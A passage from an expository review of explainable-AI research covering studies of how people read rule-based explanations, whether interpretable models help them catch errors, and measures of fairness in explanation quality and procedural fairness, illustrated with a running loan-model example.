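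For surrogates with outer and inner rules, *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* limits the number of rules and the number of tests that any one condition can combine. It also penalises the total number of tests and the use of the same feature in both outer and inner rules. It treats overlap between rules separately, under unambiguity, because a very short set of rules can still give two answers for the same case.

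The paper also reports two small studies of people using surrogates for a neural network that detects depression. In the first, 33 people each saw one of three kinds of surrogate. Those who saw the two-layer rules answered 94.5 percent of questions correctly and took an average of 160 seconds per question. In the second, 11 people saw the outer rules rearranged around the features that each question mentioned. They answered 98.3 percent correctly and took an average of 78 seconds. The groups are too small for precise comparisons, but the time fell by about half, which suggests that effort depends on how well an explanation fits the reader's question. None of these measures captures that fit.

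### What slows readers down

Two larger studies tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down the most. The researchers wrote rules by hand about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to put accuracy first and speed second.

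In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people and kept the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Each person checked whether recommendations of food or medicine agreed with the rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 367. They also asked people to work out the recommendation from the rules, and to decide whether changing one input would change whether a recommendation was correct.

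The table gives the estimated number of seconds that each change added to a correct answer, first for food and then for medicine.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8, 3.3 | 1.0, 1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 1.3, 1.7 | 1.6, 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4, 4.6 | 5.9, 6.0 |
| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them out each time | 15.3, 11.8 | 7.9, 13.0 |
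| One more repetition of the relevant inputs | 2.4, 2.1 | 0.9, 1.9 |

New concepts slowed readers the most in both studies. In the later study, the effect of length was statistically clear for only one of the two subjects, and the effect of repetition was clear for neither. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), the conference version of that study, also ranks new concepts first, then size, then repetition. It recommends that designers restrict the kinds of complexity that burden readers most, because any restriction may reduce a model's accuracy.

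The fourth row surprised the researchers. People were faster when a rule spelled out a phrase such as "checking the news or coughing" than when the rules first defined that phrase as "windy" and then used the new word. The researchers had expected the named concept to help, much as "CIA" is easier to remember than three separate letters. One likely reason for the result is that readers already know what the CIA is but had to look up the definition of "windy". If so, a credit notice that groups several features under "payment history" should help applicants, but one that introduces the lender's own risk index probably won't.

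The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. In the experiments on length, Lage and colleagues found that participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed input would matter than to work out a recommendation, which is as much time as a dozen or more extra lines would add. Participants also made more mistakes on the questions about changed inputs. A declined applicant faces such a question when wondering whether a smaller debt would have changed the decision.

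Complexity had little effect on accuracy in either study. One likely reason is that the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, so harder rules mainly made people slower. The practice questions had also screened out careless or confused participants. An applicant who gets a long letter can stop reading, so these results may underestimate the harm of complexity. Participants also gave worse ease-of-use ratings to explanations that took them longer, but Lage and colleagues point out that people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

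### Whether simple models help people catch mistakes

Being able to read an explanation quickly is only useful if it helps with something else, such as noticing that the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

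In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Participants would have done better by following the model on ordinary apartments, because it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the weight on bathrooms caused it. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

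The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. Two further experiments support this:

- In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model. Those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistake.
- In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the mistake without the warning, but made no clear difference with it.

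The number of features seemed to have little effect on whether people caught the mistake. But in the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors in their own estimates. A small model therefore helps people predict what it will do, but these experiments give no reason to think it helps them notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the model itself rather than a post-hoc explanation, but a feature attribution would show similar numbers.

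### Trust without understanding

A short explanation may also make people trust a model more than they should, because they mistake understanding a three-line list for understanding the model. The first apartment experiment gives this objection some support. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, but their decisions were no better. However, the difference was small and did not reappear in the second experiment. The more confident group also did understand the model better than the others, since they were best at guessing its predictions.

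Other evidence suggests that long explanations can be more dangerous than short ones. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of medical decision aids by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations raised trust and led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust. People may treat detail as a sign that the system is competent, whether or not they understand it. It therefore seems wrong to direct the objection only at short explanations, though a good complexity score still seems to be no evidence of understanding. Researchers can test understanding directly, for example by asking people what the model would do with a different input.

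One reply is to keep the longer explanation and make people work through it. Subhash and colleagues point to 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that encourage people to stay engaged with complex information. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a harder explanation may do this by itself, by making people think more slowly and carefully. In their experiments, accuracy rose slightly as they added new concepts, most clearly for medicine. Lage and colleagues did not find this effect, so it is a weak reason for making explanations harder. A better reason for making some explanations longer comes from a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate idea of how a recommendation system worked.

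Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest changing when people see the information. A system could warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own judgement before showing the model's prediction, and hide the model's details until someone asks for them. The researchers tested the warning directly, and their third experiment indirectly supports asking people to judge first. A bank could use both methods with its loan officers. Declined applicants see the explanation only after the decision, so hiding the details until requested suits them better. The bank could send them a short notice and provide the full list of contributions to anyone who asks.

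## Fairness as equal explanation quality across groups

An explanation method can be faithful, robust and brief on average but still work poorly for one group. In Dai and colleagues' hospital example, doctors distrust a faulty model for men but trust it for women, for whom its explanations are less accurate. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about surrogates that imitate a model less accurately for one group than for another.

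This standard applies to the quality of the explanations, not the fairness of the model. The loan model subtracts 1.5 points for belonging to one group, which is hard to defend, but a method that reports every contribution correctly for every applicant still explains the model equally well to both groups.

### Measuring the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues start from a surrogate's faithfulness F, for example the share of people for whom the surrogate and the model give the same decision. They calculate F for everybody and for each group, and then compare the results in two ways:

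maximum gap = max over groups g ( F for everybody − F for g )

mean gap = average over all pairs of groups g, h of | F for g − F for h |

The maximum gap is the difference between overall faithfulness and faithfulness for the worst-served group. The mean gap is the average difference in faithfulness between pairs of groups. Suppose a bank has 800 applicants in group A, 100 in B and 100 in C, and a surrogate agrees with the bank's model on 96, 90 and 80 percent of them respectively. Overall agreement is 93.8 percent, so the maximum gap is 13.8 points. The three pairs of groups differ by 6, 16 and 10 points, so the mean gap is 10.7 points.

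Dai and colleagues test whether the groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain. Besides faithfulness, they use these scores:

- Stability, their term for robustness, is how much the explanation changes on average after they add a little noise to a person's record.
- Consistency is how much it changes when they run the method again on the same record with a different random seed.
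- Sparsity is the number of features with a contribution above 0.01.

If a doctor reruns the method and relies only on explanations that come out the same each time, a consistency gap would lead her to use explanations more often for one group, which could affect treatment. A sparsity gap may be justified. If the model uses more features for women than for men, the explanations for women should be longer, and forcing them to equal length would make them less faithful. Dai and colleagues therefore attribute any gap in faithfulness or consistency to the explanation method, but accept that a gap in stability or sparsity may come from the model.

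### The first experiments

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates: a small decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Neither the models nor the surrogates received the protected attribute. The table gives the gaps in agreement with the neural network, in percentage points.

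| Prediction | Groups | LIME, mean gap | LIME, maximum gap | Tree, mean gap | Tree, maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2 sexes | 20.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | 5 racial groups | 12.2 | 21.4 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | 2 sexes | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | 2 racial groups | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

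The paper's main figures are gaps of up to 7 percent between groups and shortfalls of up to 21 percent from the average. The 7 percent figure understates the gap for LIME, whose agreement with the network differed by 20.6 points between men and women in the income data. The gaps were mostly smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear surrogates suit a linear model.

The group with the worst explanations was not always a minority. In the income data, LIME's maximum gap is only a third of its mean gap. With two groups, this can happen only if the sex with worse explanations makes up about two thirds of the people and so pulls down the overall average. For the two global surrogates, the largest group had the lowest faithfulness in 7 of 16 combinations of dataset, model and surrogate.

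SHAP showed no gap between groups when it used every feature, but this result means little. For LIME and SHAP, Balagopalan and colleagues checked only whether the explanation reproduced the model's output for each person. SHAP's contributions always add up to that output, so its explanations pass for everyone. The false list for the declined loan applicant, −3, −1.5 and 0, would also pass. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short. LIME's gaps also grew with fewer features.

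Dai and colleagues tested six methods on a logistic regression and a neural network, using data on credit, school performance and rearrest. They compared the sexes in the first two datasets and racial groups in the third. Of 162 tests, 30 found a significant gap:

| Property | Significant gaps | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (noise added to all but the top five features) | 11 | 36 |
| Faithfulness (top five features match the regression's coefficients) | 2 | 18 |
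| Sparsity | 11 | 36 |
| Stability | 5 | 36 |
| Consistency | 1 | 36 |

If there were no gaps anywhere, about eight of the 162 tests would come out significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level. Thirty is clearly more than that, but some of them are probably accidents, and the paper reports no correction for the number of tests. Each test also compared only five averages per group, one from each of five random splits of the data. Real gaps are hard to detect with so few values, so the 132 negative results don't show that the groups were treated equally.

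SHAP had significant gaps in 8 of its 27 tests in Dai and colleagues' study, more than any other method except integrated gradients, which had 9. It looked perfect in the other study because that study tested whether its contributions added up to the right total, while Dai and colleagues tested whether the features it ranked highest were the ones that mattered.

### Possible causes

A surrogate can fit one group better even without data on group membership. Suppose the model's boundary between approval and refusal is straight in the region where most men's records lie and bends where most women's lie. A straight-line surrogate will then copy the model's decisions about men more accurately. If this causes the gaps between groups, they should be larger for more complicated models, and in the noise test by Dai and colleagues, 7 of the 11 significant gaps occurred with neural networks.

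The explanation also requires the features to carry information about group membership. Balagopalan and colleagues could predict the protected attribute from the other features better than chance in all four of their datasets. When they kept only ten features of the intensive-care data that had no measurable relationship to sex, the gaps in agreement for the global surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. However, a model with so few features predicted death for only about 3 percent of patients, so a surrogate could agree with it on most patients by always predicting survival. The decision tree still had a gap of up to 6.6 points in AUC, which depends on how the surrogate ranks patients.

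Balagopalan and colleagues also tried making the model itself fairer. For the law students, they trained a neural network with a smaller demographic parity gap, and the decision tree's mean gap in agreement fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. Part of this fall came from a difference in class balancing, because they had trained the original network on equal numbers of passes and failures but did not do this for the fairer one. Without that balancing, the gap in agreement for the original network was only 3.9 points.

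Other work adds to the list of causes. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Mhasawade and colleagues that examines small samples, differences in the data between groups, and the complexity of the model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) groups the causes by how the data represent each group, how badly the explanation method suits the model, and how far members of each group can act on what they are told.

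Training surrogates differently might help if they fit some people badly. Balagopalan and colleagues changed LIME so that it fits its linear model once, gives more weight to the altered copies that model got wrong, and fits again. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. For the decision tree, they repeated examples from smaller groups until every group had the same number. This did not consistently reduce the gaps, and it made one considerably larger.

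### Effects on decisions

There is less evidence that such gaps harm anyone. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer at a law school who sees a model's prediction and an explanation of it. They assumed the following chances that the officer decides correctly:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

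The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged beer reviews with the help of LIME. The researchers chose the other two figures as reasonable estimates. In the simulation, larger gaps in faithfulness between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of decisions. They estimate that among more than 60,000 applicants a year, over 200, or roughly one in 300, would get a wrong decision because of unequal explanations.

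The bottom row of the table contradicts the hospital example. Dai and colleagues expect an accurate explanation to expose a faulty model, but the simulation assumes that a poor explanation is more likely to expose it, because it looks odd and makes the officer suspicious. Poor explanations still do harm overall in the simulation, but only because the model is usually right and they sometimes lead the officer to reject a correct prediction. Both accounts are plausible, and they imply that different groups suffer when the model is wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed to settle what happens in practice.

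### Gaps that come from the model

Zhao, Wang and Derr (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability*, interpret a quality gap differently. They treat it as a sign that the model is biased in how it reaches its decisions, even if its decisions are balanced. They take the best K percent of all explanations and compare the groups in two ways:

ratio gap = | share of group 0 in the best K percent − share of group 1 in the best K percent |

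value gap = | average quality of group 0's explanations in the best K percent − the same for group 1 |

The value gap was added because two groups can have equal shares of good explanations while one group's good explanations are always better than the other's. But both measures cover only the best explanations, and the worst ones are more likely to harm people.

The loan model shows how a gap can arise even when every explanation is correct. Take the declined applicant, with income −1, debt +1 and group 1, and a second person who differs only in belonging to group 0. Both correctly learn that income contributed −2 and that it was the most important feature. A researcher who tests this by setting income back to the reference gets these results:

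| | Chance of refusal | Chance after income is reset | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 98.9% | 92.4% | 6.5 points |
| Group 0 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22.2 points |

Measured by comprehensiveness, the second explanation is more than three times as good as the first. The difference comes entirely from the 1.5 points that the model subtracts for group membership, which leave the first applicant so far below the threshold that no single change matters much. So Zhao and colleagues are right that a quality gap can reflect a biased model. For the same reason, the gap doesn't prove that one group gets less accurate explanations. If the groups differed in income for reasons unrelated to bias, that would also produce a similar gap.

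Their results suggest that gaps in explanation quality and bias in outcomes can change separately. They trained models to reduce both. On German credit data, the demographic parity gap fell from 39.8 to 7.2 points, but the ratio gap rose from 4.5 to 10.0 and the value gap from 8.9 to 12.9. On the other three datasets, the ratio gap fell and the value gap hardly changed.

This problem affects most tests that alter the input, including the noise test that produced 11 of Dai and colleagues' significant gaps. Their comparison with the regression's coefficients avoids it, and only 2 of its 18 tests were significant. Those two involved SHAP and integrated gradients, which report contributions instead of rates, so the mismatch with the coefficients may not be an error. Balagopalan and colleagues' measure is also more direct, since it compares the surrogate's decisions with the model's, but a group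 with many people near the threshold will show more disagreements from errors of the same size. In the income data, LIME's gap was 20.6 points in agreement but only 3.0 in AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Later studies

Dhaini and colleagues ran the largest follow-up, which used text. They applied six explanation methods to five language models and compared explanations for male and female inputs on seven measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4 percent showed a significant gap. In 54.8 percent, the gap was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a small effect.

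In many of these combinations, the model's task was to identify the gender in pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". The researchers also trained two models from scratch on these sentences alone, and more than 80 percent of the runs still showed a significant gap. Because the two halves of the data were otherwise identical, they conclude that biased training data cannot be the only cause and that explanation methods contribute.

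The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. A two-class classifier may learn to detect female words and label everything else male. Deleting "she" would then change its answer and deleting "he" would not, so a correct explanation would score higher on the female sentence. Dhaini and colleagues found that, for a given model, the faithfulness gap often favoured the same gender whichever explanation method they used. They take this to mean that which gender does better depends more on the model than on the method.

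The gaps were less common when gender mattered less to the task. On data about rearrest, the largest model, RoBERTa, showed no robustness gap in any run with any of the six methods. Two of the faithfulness measures avoid nonsensical inputs by blurring words in proportion to their importance instead of deleting them. By these measures, fewer than 40 percent of runs on the rearrest data and fewer than 20 percent of runs on a dataset of stereotypes showed a significant gap.

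Gaps can also arise when a language model turns an attribution into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the SHAP values and records of people who had received an unfavourable decision, and asked the models to explain the decision in words. They included each person's protected attribute, left it out, or changed it to another group. The models made plausible but false statements more often about some groups. Particular values in the records triggered these errors whether or not the models knew the person's group, and those values were more common in some groups. When the models knew the group, some groups also got less complete or more negative explanations.

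Using a more faithful language model removed the gaps in faithfulness, and leaving out the protected attribute removed most of the other gaps. This suggests that some gaps are errors that better tools can fix. Explanations that a language model gives for its own decisions are harder to check because there is no attribution to compare them with. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports differences between demographic groups in such explanations, but describes its measure of faithfulness as a heuristic, not a direct measure of the model's internal reasoning.

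### Using a surrogate to check for bias

Balagopalan and colleagues give another reason for measuring gaps. An auditor who cannot read a model may use a surrogate to check whether the model favours one group, so the surrogate should show the same amount of bias as the model. They prove a theorem about this requirement, called fairness preservation, for the demographic parity gap, which in lending is the difference between two groups' approval rates.

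Let B(x) be 1 if the model approves a person and 0 if it declines, and let E(x) be the surrogate's decision. The signed error is e(x) = E(x) − B(x). It is +1 if the surrogate approves someone the model declines, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if they agree. Since E(x) = B(x) + e(x) for each person, the same is true of the averages in each group:

surrogate's approval rate = model's approval rate + mean signed error

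Subtracting this equation for group 2 from the one for group 1 gives the theorem:

surrogate's gap = model's gap + (mean signed error in group 1 − mean signed error in group 2)

Suppose the model approves 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2, a gap of 20 points. A surrogate has a mean signed error of −5 points in group 1 and +10 in group 2, so it approves 55 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 2. The difference in errors, −15 points, reduces the gap to 20 − 15 = 5 points. An auditor who relied on the surrogate would miss three quarters of the model's gap.

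The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any surrogate. But it is about signed errors, in which mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, whereas faithfulness usually means agreement, which counts every mistake against the surrogate. Equal agreement across groups therefore doesn't guarantee that the surrogate shows the model's bias.

Suppose each group has 100 people, and the model approves 60 in group 1 and 40 in group 2. The surrogate declines 10 of the 60 people the model approves in group 1, and approves 10 of the 60 the model declines in group 2. It matches the model on every other decision.

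| | Model approves | Surrogate approves | Agreement | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 50 | 90% | −10 points |
| Group 2 | 40 | 50 | 90% | +10 points |

The surrogate agrees with the model on 90 percent of each group, so the faithfulness gap is zero. But the surrogate approves both groups at the same rate, while the model's approval rates differ by 20 points. An auditor who relied on the surrogate would miss that difference.

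A surrogate can also agree with the model less often in one group than in the other and still reproduce the model's bias in approval rates exactly. Suppose it wrongly declines 10 people in group 1, wrongly approves 10 others in the same group, and makes no mistakes in group 2. Agreement is then 80 percent in group 1 and 100 percent in group 2, but the approval rates remain 60 and 40 percent.

The surrogate's demographic parity gap can differ from the model's by up to the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points from agreement alone, a surrogate equally faithful to both groups would have to agree with the model on at least 97.5 percent of each. It is much easier to measure the signed errors directly, which Balagopalan and colleagues also did. For LIME on the income data, agreement differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the mean signed error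 in the predicted probabilities differed by only 0.8. The difference between men's and women's average probabilities was therefore almost the same in LIME's explanations as in the model.

### Equalizing quality or raising the worst-off group

The easiest way to close a gap in explanation quality between groups is to make the better explanations worse. In the hospital example, doctors would then trust the faulty model for everyone, so more men would be misdiagnosed and women's diagnoses would not improve.

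Balagopalan and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and Subhash and colleagues repeat it. Both cite research on predictive models in which attempts to equalize performance across groups tended to leave everyone worse off. Balagopalan and colleagues expect a similar conflict between equal faithfulness and high overall faithfulness. In such cases, they suggest choosing the explanation method that is most faithful for its worst-served group.

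Suppose a bank can choose between three surrogates, and group A makes up 90 percent of its applicants. The table gives each surrogate's agreement with the model.

| Surrogate | Group A | Group B | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 75% | 93.0% | 20 points |
| Q | 78% | 78% | 78.0% | 0 points |
| R | 90% | 84% | 89.4% | 6 points |

A bank that looked only at the overall figure would choose P, which is the worst of the three for group B. One that wanted the smallest gap would choose Q, although R is better for both groups. One that looked at the worst-served group would choose R. This last rule seems the best of the three, because it never lowers one group's quality just to match another's. However, group A scores 5 points lower with R than with P, and someone has to judge whether group B's 9-point gain justifies this.

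The loss in overall faithfulness may be small in practice. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME and the decision tree, they chose the settings that gave the worst-served group the highest faithfulness, and overall faithfulness did not change significantly. But the retraining often failed to close the gaps, so this is only weak evidence that larger improvements would also have little effect on overall faithfulness.

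Choosing an explanation method by its results for the worst-served group also requires enough people in each group to measure how faithful the explanations are. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, because the samples would have been too small. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' credit data, only 2 of the 100 people sampled were not foreign workers. A bank that chose its method by the results for those two people would be relying mostly on chance.

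## Fairness as the same reasons for people who are alike

Some researchers call explanations fair when people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same reasons, whatever their group. Equally faithful explanations for every group do not guarantee this, because a model may judge the groups on different grounds.

In *Explanation Difference*, Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a man and a woman who apply for a loan and are identical apart from sex. The model approves both, but it penalises the woman more heavily for debt, and it rewards the man mainly for income and the woman mainly for education. Germino and colleagues object that this gives a woman who wants a loan an incentive to avoid debt and get as much education as she can, even at the expense of income, which is hard to do.

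A lender might approve men and women at the same rate but judge men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, call this "hidden procedural bias", because measures that compare only outcomes miss it. In their view, such a lender breaks US lending law.

### Roots in procedural justice

The idea comes from work on procedural justice, which concerns how people reach decisions rather than what they decide. In their survey of fair explanations, Popoola and Sheppard trace it to the philosopher John Rawls and to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied how people judge legal procedures. Rawls described cases in which a just process makes its outcome just, even if nobody could have said beforehand what the just outcome was. Thibaut and Walker found in the 1970s that people accept unfavourable outcomes more readily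 when they think the process was fair. In 1980, Gerald Leventhal added a rule of consistency, that the same criteria should apply to everyone at all times.

Thibaut and Walker's work supports using the same criteria for everyone. It supports comparing feature attributions less strongly, because they studied how people perceive a process, and few people see the numbers behind a credit score.

### The condition and the loan model

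Popoola and Sheppard turn the idea into a condition, explanation invariance:

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

Among people with the same relevant features, explanations must have the same distribution in every group defined by the protected attribute. The relevant features are all the features except the protected attribute and its proxies.

We can illustrate the condition by comparing both the declined loan applicant and the otherwise identical person in group 0 with the same reference applicant.

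| | Income | Debt | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in group 1 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Applicant in group 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

The bank declines both, and both lists are exactly right. But the lists differ by 1.5 in one entry, so the condition fails, and a more accurate explanation method would not change that. Subhash and colleagues take such a difference between faithful explanations as a sign that the model may be unfair. This leaves open whether the explanation is also at fault.

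The condition refers to distributions because people with the same relevant features can still differ in other ways. Suppose the bank stops using group membership and instead deducts 1.5 points for living in a certain district, where 90 percent of group 1 and 10 percent of group 0 live. If those shares are the same at every level of income and debt, then among people with the same income and debt, 90 percent of group 1 and 10 percent of group 0 get −1.5 for their address. The condition fails because these distributions differ, even though group membership is not an input to the model.

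Popoola and Sheppard add five axioms for a fair explanation system:

- **Process consistency:** similar people from different groups get similar explanations.
- **Counterfactual stability:** a person's explanation stays about the same if only the protected attribute changes.
- **Distributional parity:** the explanations for each group, taken as a whole, have similar distributions.
- **Actionability symmetry:** acting on an explanation costs about the same, on average, in each group.
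- **Epistemic accessibility:** members of every group are equally able to understand, contest and act on their explanations.

No existing measure covers the last axiom, and the third requires more than the condition does. Suppose the bank uses only income and debt, and average income is 0.75 lower in group 1. People with the same income and debt get identical explanations, so the condition holds. But income's average contribution is 1.5 points lower in group 1, so distributional parity fails.

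### Comparing matched people

Few applicants have an exact double in another group, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, compare near matches. Their measure, GPF (group procedural fairness), works as follows:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar person in the other group for each of them. Then do the same in the other direction, which gives 100 pairs.
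2. Calculate everyone's SHAP values.
3. Test whether the two groups' SHAP values differ by more than chance would explain.

The score is the test's p-value, so a high score is good. Wang and colleagues count a model as unfair if it scores 0.05 or less.

They tried the measure on one artificial and eight real datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and rearrest. Neural networks that clearly favoured one group scored 0.012 or less on all nine. Networks meant to be fair, which used only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, scored at least 0.94 on every dataset except the German credit data, where the score was 0.525. That test set had only 200 people, so the matched pairs were not very alike. When the researchers looked for matches among all 1,000 people in the dataset, the score rose to 0.708.

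A p-value also does not measure the size of a difference. The test can miss a real bias when there are few pairs, as it did for some of the biased networks, and with enough pairs it would detect differences too small to matter.

Similar reasons for similar people don't guarantee equal outcomes across groups. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the COMPAS data, and its score of 0.619 on the test showed no clear difference in the network's reasons for similar people of different races. But the share of people the network predicted would reoffend differed by 23.9 percentage points between the racial groups.

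### Switching the protected attribute

Germino and colleagues avoid the need for matches. They switch the protected attribute in each person's record, recalculate the attribution, and add up the changes:

EDiff = average over people of Σⱼ | φⱼ(x with A = 0) − φⱼ(x with A = 1) |

The best value is 0. The original loan model has an EDiff of 1.5, because the switch changes only the contribution of group membership. The model that uses the district instead has an EDiff of 0, because the switch changes none of its inputs. EDiff can therefore miss discrimination through a proxy such as the district.

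In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard object that changing someone's race but not their address may describe a kind of person who rarely exists. They instead match each applicant with a real person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome, such as repaying a loan, and the most similar financial features. The matching ignores address, so it could detect the deduction for living in the district. They acknowledge that the method is limited because lenders only learn whether approved applicants repay.

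The attributions for both people in a pair also need to use the same reference. Popoola and Sheppard imagine an applicant who earns $60,000, from a group that averages $50,000, and a match who earns $62,000, from a group that averages $55,000. If each is compared with their own group, their incomes are $10,000 and $7,000 above the reference. The attributions then differ in the wrong direction, even though the model treats income identically for both. If the first group's average is the reference for both, the figures are $10,000 and $12,000, which reflects the $2,000 difference in income.

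### The cost in accuracy

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train networks to make predictions about similar people for similar reasons. They match each person with the most similar member of the other group and penalise the network for differences between the gradients for the two people. Across seven datasets, the average GPF score rose from 0.158 to 0.917, and the demographic parity gap fell from 19.1 to 12.2 points.

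Their earlier paper describes two other methods, which both start by finding the features whose SHAP values differ most clearly between matched groups. One method then removes these features and retrains the network, while the other trains the existing network further to rely on them less. In the income data, the features always included sex and "relationship", which has values such as "husband" and "wife".

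| Method | Datasets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise differences between matched people | 7 | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Remove the features and retrain | 9 | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Reduce reliance on the features | 9 | 83.3% | 81.5% |

The average loss of accuracy is small, but it varies by dataset. With the penalty on matched people, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on a bank-marketing dataset that the researchers had resampled to make it more biased. On the COMPAS data, accuracy hardly changed, but the demographic parity gap grew from 23.9 to 26.1 points.

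Germino and colleagues trained networks on nine datasets with three aims: good predictions, equal rates of positive outcomes, and a low EDiff. They measured prediction by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. They then varied the weight given to each aim and found that their method was best for 59 percent of the possible weightings, compared with 17 percent for the next best. The comparison favours their method, because none of the other five methods was designed to lower EDiff. Networks trained only to lower EDiff had the worst average rank for F1. A model can have an EDiff of 0 and still be useless, for example if it gives everyone the same score.

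Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, report almost no loss of predictive performance. They calculate each person's integrated gradients from two references, the average of each group's members who share that person's true outcome, and penalise the difference between the two attributions during training. On four datasets, this difference fell by 65 to 82 percent compared with ordinary training, and F1 changed by at most 0.007.

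However, their penalty doesn't measure explanation invariance. The loan model uses only income and debt, so it treats people with the same income and debt identically. But if the two reference incomes differ by 0.75, the same applicant's income contribution differs by 1.5 between the references, before any rescaling. The penalty therefore discourages the use of any feature whose average differs between groups, even a relevant one. Two months later, in the paper with the $60,000 example, the same researchers warned that differences between group references can look like discrimination.

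### When equal outcomes require different reasons

Wang and colleagues also tested three standard methods for equalizing outcomes. The methods reduced the demographic parity gap, but GPF scores stayed near zero on most datasets. On the COMPAS and law-school data, the reasons had been fairly similar at first but became less similar. The networks had started to favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the advantage the data gave the other group.

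The loan model shows why this happens. Suppose the bank uses only income and debt, and lower incomes reduce group 1's average score by 1.5 points. The bank can equalize the averages by adding 1.5 points to the score of everyone in group 1, but then people in different groups with the same income and debt get different explanations again. *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?* (2024) warns that people may see such differences as unequal treatment and be less willing to accept the system.

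In one run on the law-school data, Germino and colleagues compared their model with one trained by another method to equalize outcomes. The gap between men and women in predicted passes was under 0.3 points for both models, but EDiff was 0.03 for their model and 0.43 for the other. The other model counted being male against applicants, which offset men's advantage on other features.

Equalizing outcomes can make the reasons more or less equal. Of the five rival methods that Germino and colleagues tested, three ranked better on EDiff than an ordinary network and two ranked worse. In Popoola and Sheppard's experiments, differences in error rates between groups explained only about 6 percent of the variation in their measure of unequal reasons. *MESD* (2026), which compares subgroups defined by several protected attributes at once, finds that training for equal outcomes does not correct unequal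 reasoning.

So a bank can't assume that fixing one problem will fix the other, and sometimes it has to choose which to fix. Germino and colleagues accept some difference in treatment to correct for existing inequality, but they want the smallest difference that achieves fair outcomes.

### Who decides which features are relevant

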